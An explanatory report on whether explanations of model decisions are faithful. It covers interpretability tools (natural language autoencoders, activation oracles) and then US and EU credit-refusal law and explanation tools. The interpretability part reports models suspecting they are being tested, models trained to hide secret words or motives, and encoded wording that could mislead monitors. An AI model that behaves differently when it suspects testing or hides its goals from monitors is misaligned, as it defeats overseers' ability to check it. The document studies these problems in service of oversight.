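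Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims in descriptions of ordinary texts and compare them with the texts. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about names or details. Zhang and Turner, who later tested the method, give the rates for Opus 4.6 as 64 percent for themes, 28 percent for named entities and 24 percent for details. Most of the false claims were still related to the text.

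A claim in a description was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this pattern was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. Joint training didn't reduce the rate of false claims. The team therefore reads descriptions for recurring themes and tries to confirm what it finds by other methods.

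All these figures are for claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading that text. Claims about the model's reasoning could be more reliable or less so, and there is no text to check them against.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction is the wrong test of an explanation. A description can identify an activation well enough for the reconstructor to rebuild it and still be wrong about what the activation does. They compare this to a witness who describes a suspect well enough for the police to find them, but may be wrong about what the suspect did that night.

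Suppose a verbalizer describes an activation in the bank's language model as "a file with several short jobs, which counts against the applicant". The reconstructor may use only the first half, in which case replacing the second half with "which the model ignores" would give the same score. If the second half does affect the reconstruction, the score depends on whether it brings R(z) closer to h, which is not the same as whether it is true.

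Šekrst and Geld don't think the rhyme experiment answers this objection. Changing the description did change what the model wrote, but they say this evidence came from steering the model and watching its output, and that the reconstruction score contributed nothing. They are right about the score, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions.

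The advice to confirm descriptions by other methods works for rhymes and faulty training data. The more serious part of the objection is that the tool is mainly meant to detect things like hidden goals, for which there may be no other evidence. For example, Anthropic found signs that Claude suspected a test on 26 percent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. As expected, these signs became more frequent when the team steered the model towards the idea of a test and less frequent when they steered it away.

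Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use. But that state might represent the artificial style of the prompts rather than a belief about being tested, and the experiments would give the same results either way. The benchmarks with a planted motive or secret word partly solve this problem because the researchers know the right answer, but they know it only for models they have set up this way.

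### Changing one claim at a time

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (July 2026), Dingeto tested how much individual claims matter to the reconstruction, using the public autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Dingeto changed each of 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions to a false alternative and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Only about 2 percent of the changes made a noticeable difference (1.6 to 4.2 percent, depending on the threshold). Paraphrasing whole descriptions did little harm, but hiding their content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend on the gist of a description.

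The 2 percent is a lower bound, because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control, a related method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. A more robust finding is that probes recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as the gist. Many of the details were probably never in the activations, so the verbalizer could only guess them.

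Zhang and Turner, also using Qwen2.5-7B, changed the summaries used at the start of training. In one experiment, every summary ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Joint training removed this sentence from the descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes can't help tell activations apart. This is reassuring, since it means joint training removes some of the quirks in Claude's summaries.

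The other main experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) is much less reassuring. An autoencoder trained on deliberately false summaries written by Claude reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the standard version, although only 0.7 percent of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6 percent for the standard version. Joint training improved the standard version's score but made its descriptions less accurate, with the share of plausible claims falling from 21 percent to 7.6 percent.

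Part of the explanation may be that a few true words account for most of the FVE. The false summaries nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly. When Zhang and Turner kept only the last paragraph of each ordinary summary, which covers the last token, the autoencoder still reached an FVE of 0.67. The Opus 4.6 descriptions are far more accurate than those from these small models, yet the Opus autoencoder's FVE was only about 0.61, so a higher FVE doesn't indicate that one autoencoder's descriptions are more truthful than another's.

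### Private codes and false accounts

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. In the example with two activations, suppose the verbalizer swaps the words "loan application" and "recipe" in every description, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. Both reconstructions stay the same, so the FVE is still 0.72, but both descriptions are now false. The proof shows only that this can happen, and starting from ordinary summaries makes such a complete swap unlikely.

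Smaller swaps do occur, at least in artificial settings. Dingeto trained autoencoders on texts generated from templates, so every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor learned to use some false wording as a signal. To detect this, Dingeto used a second reconstructor that had never been trained with the verbalizer. It relied far less on the affected wording but still relied on true claims.

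Denamganaï ran a similar check on two public autoencoders, for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, and found signs of private conventions only in Gemma's. Denamganaï also tested more directly how much the descriptions help a reader tell true accounts of a conversation from false ones. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts and up to eight false versions of each, with one or two facts changed. Another language model read the verbalizer's description and tried to pick out the true account. Because the wording of the accounts can reveal which one is true, Denamganaï repeated the test with a description of a different conversation as a baseline.

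The gain is the share of the possible improvement over that baseline, as in Mayne and colleagues' test. It was about 12 percent with Qwen's descriptions, about 25 percent with Gemma's, and 92 to 100 percent with the conversation itself. When the false accounts came from other conversations, the gains with Qwen's descriptions were 58 to 74 percent. The descriptions were therefore fairly good at identifying the conversation but poor at separating true details from false ones.

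Denamganaï also ran a hint test, which concerns the model's processing rather than the text. A linear probe on the activation could detect whether the hint had caused the model's answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. An auditor who read only the descriptions would have missed its influence.

### Proposed remedies

Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions for using the descriptions as evidence. Someone should test a sample of the claims by changing the model's internal state and watching its behaviour. Reports should separate the words that identify an activation from the claims about what it does. The amount of checking should depend on how serious a mistake would be. They also want developers to publish the rate of false claims about the text, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that nobody can check. Publishing it seems sensible as a warning, though they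 admit that the two rates may not be related.

They suggest a first test that takes little effort. An engineer edits one claim and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the result doesn't change, the score is no evidence for the claim. If it does, the engineer can use the difference to steer the model, as in the rhyme experiment. This is probably the most practical of the proposals, because the reconstructor already exists. The test would still miss some true claims, given how often steering failed even for a simple rhyme.

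Dingeto's remedy is to change the model being explained. The method, RECAP, trains small linear classifiers alongside the model so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its activations. Dingeto tested it on the very small Pythia-160M, using a list of chosen words. A newly trained verbalizer was right about which of these words had appeared in the text 44 percent of the time with the RECAP model, compared with 6 percent with the ordinary model.

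An independent probe was more reliable than the verbalizer. Given one true and one false claim, it rated the true one higher 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent on the ordinary model. When Dingeto inserted lies chosen to hurt the reconstruction score as little as possible, the probe still ranked the claims correctly 95 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent on the ordinary model. With 64 chosen words, any loss in the model's language ability was too small to detect.

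The benefit was limited to the chosen words, so RECAP brings back the fixed vocabulary that natural language autoencoders were meant to avoid. The probe also confirms only what an activation stores, and when Dingeto altered the stored content, the model's behaviour barely changed.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers. In some examples, the oracle received activations from a film review and had to say whether the review was positive. In others, it had to answer questions about the instructions a model had received, or about the words just before or after the activations.

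The oracle sometimes gave correct answers that weren't in the input, though its scores were low. On models trained to conceal a secret word, it named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The team also trained models on facts about fictional people, then gave the oracle the activations for a person's name. It answered questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" correctly about 14 percent of the time for open models and 35 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5.

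That matters because an oracle can often answer without learning anything about how the model works. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that it may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text. Someone with the transcript could answer the same question without an oracle.

The two kinds of training allow different checks. An oracle's training questions have known answers, so researchers can count how often it is right on new questions of the same kind. They can't do this for a question whose answer nobody knows, such as why the bank's model refused an applicant, so they have to hope the oracle's skill carries over. An autoencoder provides a score for any activation without needing a known answer, but that score only measures how well the description identifies the activation.

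Asking a direct question is convenient, but the question can suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that an oracle asked whether the model thinks a user is Russian could make a plausible guess, whereas a verbalizer that mentions Russian does so without being asked about it. Rewording a question changed the scores of the oracles they trained by up to 10 percent.

Oracles also answer when they should be unsure. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) observes that their answers give no indication of confidence, and cites a safety test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Negative answers can also mislead. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines how retrained oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle reports no sign that the postcode mattered, the information may still be in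 the activation.

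## Legal duties to give the true reasons for a decision

US and EU law both require a bank that refuses someone credit to give the real reasons, whereas researchers can decide for themselves how carefully to check an explanation. Lawmakers have been much less specific about how anyone would find out if the bank's stated reasons weren't the real ones.

### The US notice to refused applicants

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires US lenders to give applicants reasons for their decisions. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments, which shows that Congress wanted applicants to learn, for example, that they had moved to the area too recently, had just changed jobs or already owed too much. Before the amendments, a lender might tell applicants only that they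 didn't meet its standards.

Under Regulation B, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must send an adverse-action notice that includes the specific reasons or instructions for getting them.

The CFPB's official interpretation of this rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The reasons must therefore be faithful to the decision, whether or not they seem plausible. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must state "age of automobile", even if its connection to repaying a loan is unclear. The lender must also give every other principal reason.

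The lender needn't, however, explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. If a network approves an application and a loan officer then rejects it, the notice must give the factors the officer reviewed. A lender also can't just list the factors that lowered the applicant's credit score, since those explain only the score.

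Lenders may use various methods to work out which factors were the principal ones. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Another is to compare them with the average for all applicants. Here is an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 100:

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Average, everyone | Shortfall, just passed | Shortfall, everyone |
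|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 45 | 50 | 15 | 20 |
| Debts | 25 | 30 | 48 | 5 | 23 |
| Time in job | 20 | 27 | 30 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 75 | 102 | 128 | 27 | 53 |

A bank that gives two reasons would name payment history and time in job under the first method, but debts and payment history under the second. Regulation B allows both methods, and both pairs of reasons are true of the scorecard. One pair comes from comparing the applicant with someone who barely got a loan, and the other from comparing them with the average applicant. So even a model that anyone can read can have more than one correct list of reasons for a decision.

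### A ready-made list of reasons

Appendix C to Regulation B contains sample notices with a checklist of reasons, such as "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The checklist is a concept vocabulary that regulators chose for the whole industry. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, note that it reflects the factors lenders have historically used. Its wording is usually easier to understand than the names of a model's inputs. Lenders also have reasons to like the familiar phrases, which reduce legal uncertainty and reveal little about how they choose borrowers.

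The checklist works less well when a model uses data that the list doesn't cover. Suppose the bank buys records of rent payments, and its network lowers an applicant's score for paying late. A clerk might tick "length of residence" because it also relates to housing. An applicant who has lived in the same flat for ten years would be confused, and wouldn't think to check whether the rent record was correct.

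That notice would break the rules under the instructions in Appendix C. The relevant passage is still in the August 2026 copy on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations. A lender can't comply by ticking the closest item on the form if it isn't the factor actually used. The lender should add its own common reasons to the form, such as "inadequate down payment". The law therefore allows reasons that aren't already on the form, but the lender has to notice that one is missing and add it.

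PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending. It adds that the rights of someone refused credit over their rental history depend on how the lender obtained that history. If it came in a consumer report, the lender must name the company that supplied the report.

### Two circulars and their withdrawal

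The CFPB has twice explained how these rules apply to AI. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the agency said that lenders who base credit decisions on complex algorithms must still give specific reasons and can't excuse themselves by saying the algorithm is too opaque. In a footnote, it reminded lenders who explain a complex model with a simpler approximation to "validate the accuracy" of that method, though as Blattner and colleagues point out, it didn't specify how.

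In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI may not rely on the sample checklist when its reasons don't accurately identify the real ones.

Neither circular is in force in late 2026. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB reasoned that nobody was entitled to rely on guidance that went beyond the law, and that even lawful guidance should return only if it was needed to reduce the burden of compliance.

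ECOA, Regulation B and the official comment still apply after the withdrawal, and their wording leads fairly directly to the answers in both circulars. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) warns lenders that enforcement, supervision and private lawsuits will continue, and that state examiners, plaintiffs and courts may have adopted the withdrawn positions. The main loss is probably the footnote on validation, because the official comment accepts several methods for selecting reasons but doesn't tell lenders to test whether a method works on a complex model.

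A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require banks to disclose that they used AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and give them a way to correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The applicant in the rent example could then discover the late payments even if the notice gave a different reason, but a long list of data wouldn't show which items affected the decision.

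### Testing explanation tools on 3,000 refusals

Blattner and colleagues showed a way to test the methods behind these notices. Their study was a joint project of Stanford researchers and FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation whose funders for this work included JPMorgan Chase. They trained several credit models on a US credit bureau's records from 2009 to 2017. They then picked 3,000 credit card applicants who would be refused under one of the models because their estimated risk of default was above 10 percent.

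Nine tools, five from companies and four open-source, each listed the four inputs that contributed most to every refusal. Three used LIME, which approximates the model's predictions near one applicant with a weighted sum of the inputs. The other six used SHAP, which gives each input a share of the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and the average predicted risk. To calculate that share, SHAP averages how much the input changes the prediction when the other inputs are known and when they aren't.

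Suppose the average risk is 5 percent. If the model knows only about an applicant's missed payments, it predicts 12 percent. If it knows only about the debts, it predicts 7 percent, and if it knows about both, 18 percent. With just these two inputs, the shares are:

missed payments = ½(12 − 5) + ½(18 − 7) = 9 points

debts = ½(7 − 5) + ½(18 − 12) = 4 points

Together they account for the full 13-point difference. A model with hundreds of inputs has too many combinations to try, so the software estimates the shares.

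The team ran two main tests. In the neighbour test, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named inputs. If the model would approve the neighbour, something other than those four inputs must have contributed to the refusal. In the change test, they improved the four inputs and recorded how often this reversed the refusal. They also ran both tests with four inputs chosen at random.

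| Inputs named by | Neighbours approved, complex models | Refusals reversed, complex models | Neighbours approved, simple model | Refusals reversed, simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four best SHAP tools | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME tools | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random choice | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

If a tool is faithful, few neighbours should be approved and many refusals should be reversed. On the complex models, the four SHAP tools were clearly better than random choice, and LIME was only slightly better. On the simple model, a logistic regression with few inputs, LIME did much better and beat SHAP on the change test. Blattner and colleagues suggest this is because LIME itself relies on linear approximations.

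The rule for picking inputs was a seemingly minor setting, but it made a big difference. The four successful SHAP tools picked the inputs that had raised the applicant's risk the most. The other two picked those with the largest effect in either direction, and the worse of them had 24 percent of neighbours approved. Such a tool would list ten years in the same job as the first reason for refusal if it had lowered the applicant's risk by more than anything else had raised it.

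At least two of the three LIME tools ranked inputs the same way, so the table is a little unfair to LIME. Still, the best LIME tool had 20 percent of neighbours approved on the complex models, compared with 6 percent for the worst of the four SHAP tools. A bank that used one of these LIME tools to explain a complex model would risk sending notices little better than guesses.

A tool could do well on the neighbour test while naming an input the model ignores, because people who match on four inputs tend to match on related ones too. To check for this, the team also changed the input most closely correlated with each named one. For all four of the best SHAP tools, changing the named inputs reduced the predicted risk more than changing the correlated ones. For LIME, this was true in only 56 percent of cases.

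Even with the best tool, improving all four inputs reversed only 15 percent of the complex models' refusals, so an applicant who fixes everything listed on the notice may well be refused again. Some applicants were far above the 10 percent limit, and a model with hundreds of inputs gives little weight to any one of them. The four principal reasons can therefore account for only a small part of the decision. The team also asked companies to find each applicant a realistic path to approval within a year, but for the complex models this usually took either many changes or implausibly large ones.

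The most faithful tools largely agreed with one another. Their disagreements were often over closely related inputs, such as whether mortgage payments were 30, 60 or 90 days late. Grouping such inputs under a broader heading like "mortgage delinquency" removed most of these disagreements. This suggests that broad terms are safer in a notice, as long as every input in the group belongs there.

But the study didn't test how lenders turn inputs into the reasons on the notice, because the credit bureau required the team to hide the names of some inputs. Lenders often automate this step, which may reduce hundreds of inputs to four phrases. The tests therefore give some evidence about causal faithfulness but none about whether "length of residence" is a fair description of the inputs behind it. The true principal reasons were also unknown for the real data, so the scores show which tools did better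 than others or than chance, but not how often a tool found those reasons.

### A refused phone contract in Vienna

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) creates a similar duty. People subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, since a 2023 ruling on the credit agency SCHUFA, calculating a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score to decide whether to accept a customer.

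The leading case on what a company must explain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in 2025. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, but the company objected that the logic was a trade secret. The company had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. The information it gave her indicated that her credit standing was very good, which, if correct, couldn't explain why the operator had turned her down.

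In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by not giving CK meaningful information, or at least by not properly justifying its refusal to do so. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the company had done enough, although the company had provided nothing new, so CK went back to court.

This time the court appointed an expert to work out what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. The list included CK's data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what it told her. The Austrian court then asked the CJEU how much of this disclosure EU law required.

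The CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after CK's first victory in court. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to produce the result. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. A company also can't escape the duty by arguing that its system is too complicated.

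The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model on the altered data. But Dun & Bradstreet could choose which changes to report, since many different ones might have led to a better score. The judges also said that if the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one the company described to CK, the company must explain the difference.

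A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data can't automatically refuse to give it. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU also ruled against an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

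CK won the right to a true explanation, but the CJEU didn't give her a general right to the material needed to check it, such as other people's scores. In a dispute over secrets, the authority or the court does the checking instead. This seems a reasonable compromise if these bodies have the skills, but the court in CK's case needed an outside expert even to decide what to ask for.

### Explanations under the AI Act

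The EU's AI Act adds two duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness.

Article 13 requires the company that develops the system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it, such as a bank, to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover, where applicable, any features that help to explain the output. The article gives the loan applicant nothing directly, but a bank that can't interpret its own system is unlikely to explain it well to the applicant.

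Under Article 86, if a bank bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, the person affected can ask the bank for an explanation, provided the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank must clearly describe the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR provision in CK's case, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could also cover a decision by a loan officer who relies on a network's score. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

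These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to National Law Review, an EU amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit assessment, to 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the delay covers most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III of the Act, which contains Article 13.

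The start date for Article 86 is less clear because the article is in Chapter IX. Read literally, it may have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in Chapter III. So the right is probably of little use before December 2027, and until then someone in CK's position would do better to rely on the GDPR.

### Ways of checking the reasons

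A provider with something to gain from a convenient explanation can produce a misleading one, so a duty to give true reasons is only as good as the checks behind it. Five kinds of check are available, and they establish quite different things:

| Check | What it can establish | Required in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping records | What information the lender had, so that others can examine the decision later | US: yes, for application data and notices. EU: the AI Act's logging duties are due in December 2027 |
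| Access for a regulator or court | Whether the stated factors change the model's output in the cases tested | EU: authorities can demand it under the GDPR. US: possible in supervision and lawsuits |
| Independent testing | How often an explanation method picks out factors that matter | No general duty |
| Technical standards | That a company followed an agreed procedure | Voluntary |
| Cryptographic proof | That a given explanation came from a given model by a given procedure | No |

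Regulation B requires lenders to keep, for 25 months, each consumer application, the information they used to evaluate it and the notices they sent. It doesn't expressly require them to keep a working copy of the model, which an examiner would need to rerun the decision.

Access to the model is the most useful check on a single disputed refusal, because an examiner can change the factor named in the notice and rerun the application. The GDPR lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need for their work, which is broad enough to include this access. In the US, PYMNTS reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. But examiners can't rerun millions of decisions, so most applicants will never benefit directly.

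Independent tests like those of Blattner and colleagues cover far more decisions at once. They could have revealed that a tool was listing factors in the applicant's favour before a bank sent any notices, but they don't show that any particular notice is right. A standard could require such tests routinely, for example by setting a maximum share of approved neighbours. Under the AI Act, companies that follow an official harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the rules it covers. The choice of tests therefore matters, because a company could meet a weak standard and still give poor explanations.

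Cryptographic proof is the newest option and the only one that could accompany every decision without exposing the model. In ExpProof, Yadav and colleagues' system, the bank's commitment to its weights works like a sealed fingerprint, C, which it publishes in advance. With each decision, it proves that it knows a set of weights w for which

fingerprint(w) = C, f_w(x) = ŷ and explain(f_w, x) = e

Here x is the application, ŷ is the decision and e is the explanation. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing except that the statement is true, so the applicant can check it without learning w.

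This would help with part of CK's problem. If Dun & Bradstreet had published a fingerprint, and both the phone operator and CK had insisted on proofs tied to it, the company couldn't have used one calculation for the operator and described another to CK without someone noticing. It also couldn't have cited trade secrets as a reason to withhold the proof.

But the proof covers only the procedure, which in ExpProof is LIME, and the LIME tools that Blattner and colleagues tested barely beat random choice on complex models. A bank could therefore attach a valid proof to a nearly useless explanation. ExpProof uses improved versions of LIME that might do better, and the same approach could in principle work with a better explanation method, though it would take more computing time. The proof also can't show that the data in x is correct, so it wouldn't reveal a false record of late rent.

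### Simple models, outcome tests or better checks

Some critics think it is a mistake to explain complex models at all in cases like these. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, whose own calculations people can follow. The explanation then matches what the model does, because no second system is needed to approximate its reasons. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. In one of Rudin's examples, a few short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as the commercial COMPAS score. Rudin proposes banning black-box models for certain decisions whenever an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder version would require companies that introduce a black-box model to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

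Blattner and colleagues trained a complex credit model, made of many decision trees, on hundreds of inputs, and a logistic regression on only a small number. Given one person who defaulted and one who didn't, the complex model ranked the defaulter as riskier 87.1 percent of the time, compared with 82.0 percent for the logistic regression. That gap could be worth a lot of money to a large lender, but it isn't clear evidence against Rudin, because we can't tell how much of it came from the extra inputs and how much from the complexity.

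Results from other models in the same study suggest that some restrictions lower performance only slightly. The companies supplied six models, including one in which each input could push the predicted risk in only one direction. All six scored between 84.4 and 87.1 percent, so that restriction lowered the score by at most 2.7 points compared with the best model. Such a model is easier to explain but still isn't simple enough to read, and nobody in the study tried to build the best possible interpretable model for comparison. Rudin's milder proposal would produce that comparison, and it is hard to see a good argument against it.

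Interpretable models would remove one source of error but not all. The scorecard at the start was fully readable, but the bank still had to choose between two lists of reasons. Someone would also have to translate the inputs into words the applicant understands.

Others, including Bordt and colleagues, would put less weight on explanations and test outcomes directly for discrimination. Blattner and colleagues' work on fair lending supports this view, because knowing the main causes of a disparity was evidently not enough to fix it. When they followed companies' advice to drop the few inputs that contributed most to racial and other disparities, fairness barely improved and the models became noticeably less accurate. Automated methods that searched for fairer models from the start worked much better.

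Outcome tests are the better tool for detecting discrimination, although lenders often lack the race data the tests require and the CFPB has stopped using disparate impact. They do much less for an individual, because a bank could approve every group at the same rate and still refuse one applicant over somebody else's unpaid rent. Congress had such applicants in mind in 1976, and they need an accurate reason to know which record to dispute.

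That is the main argument for keeping explanation duties and checking them better. Better checks don't require new technology. Regulators could ask lenders to run the neighbour and change tests on their own models, with random inputs for comparison, and to keep a working copy of each model for as long as they keep the applications. Regulators could also follow a sample of refusals from the model's inputs to the words in the letter, which Blattner and colleagues couldn't do. If changing the rent record reverses the refusal but the letter gives "length of residence" as the reason, the examiner has found a false reason without needing to understand the rest of the network.
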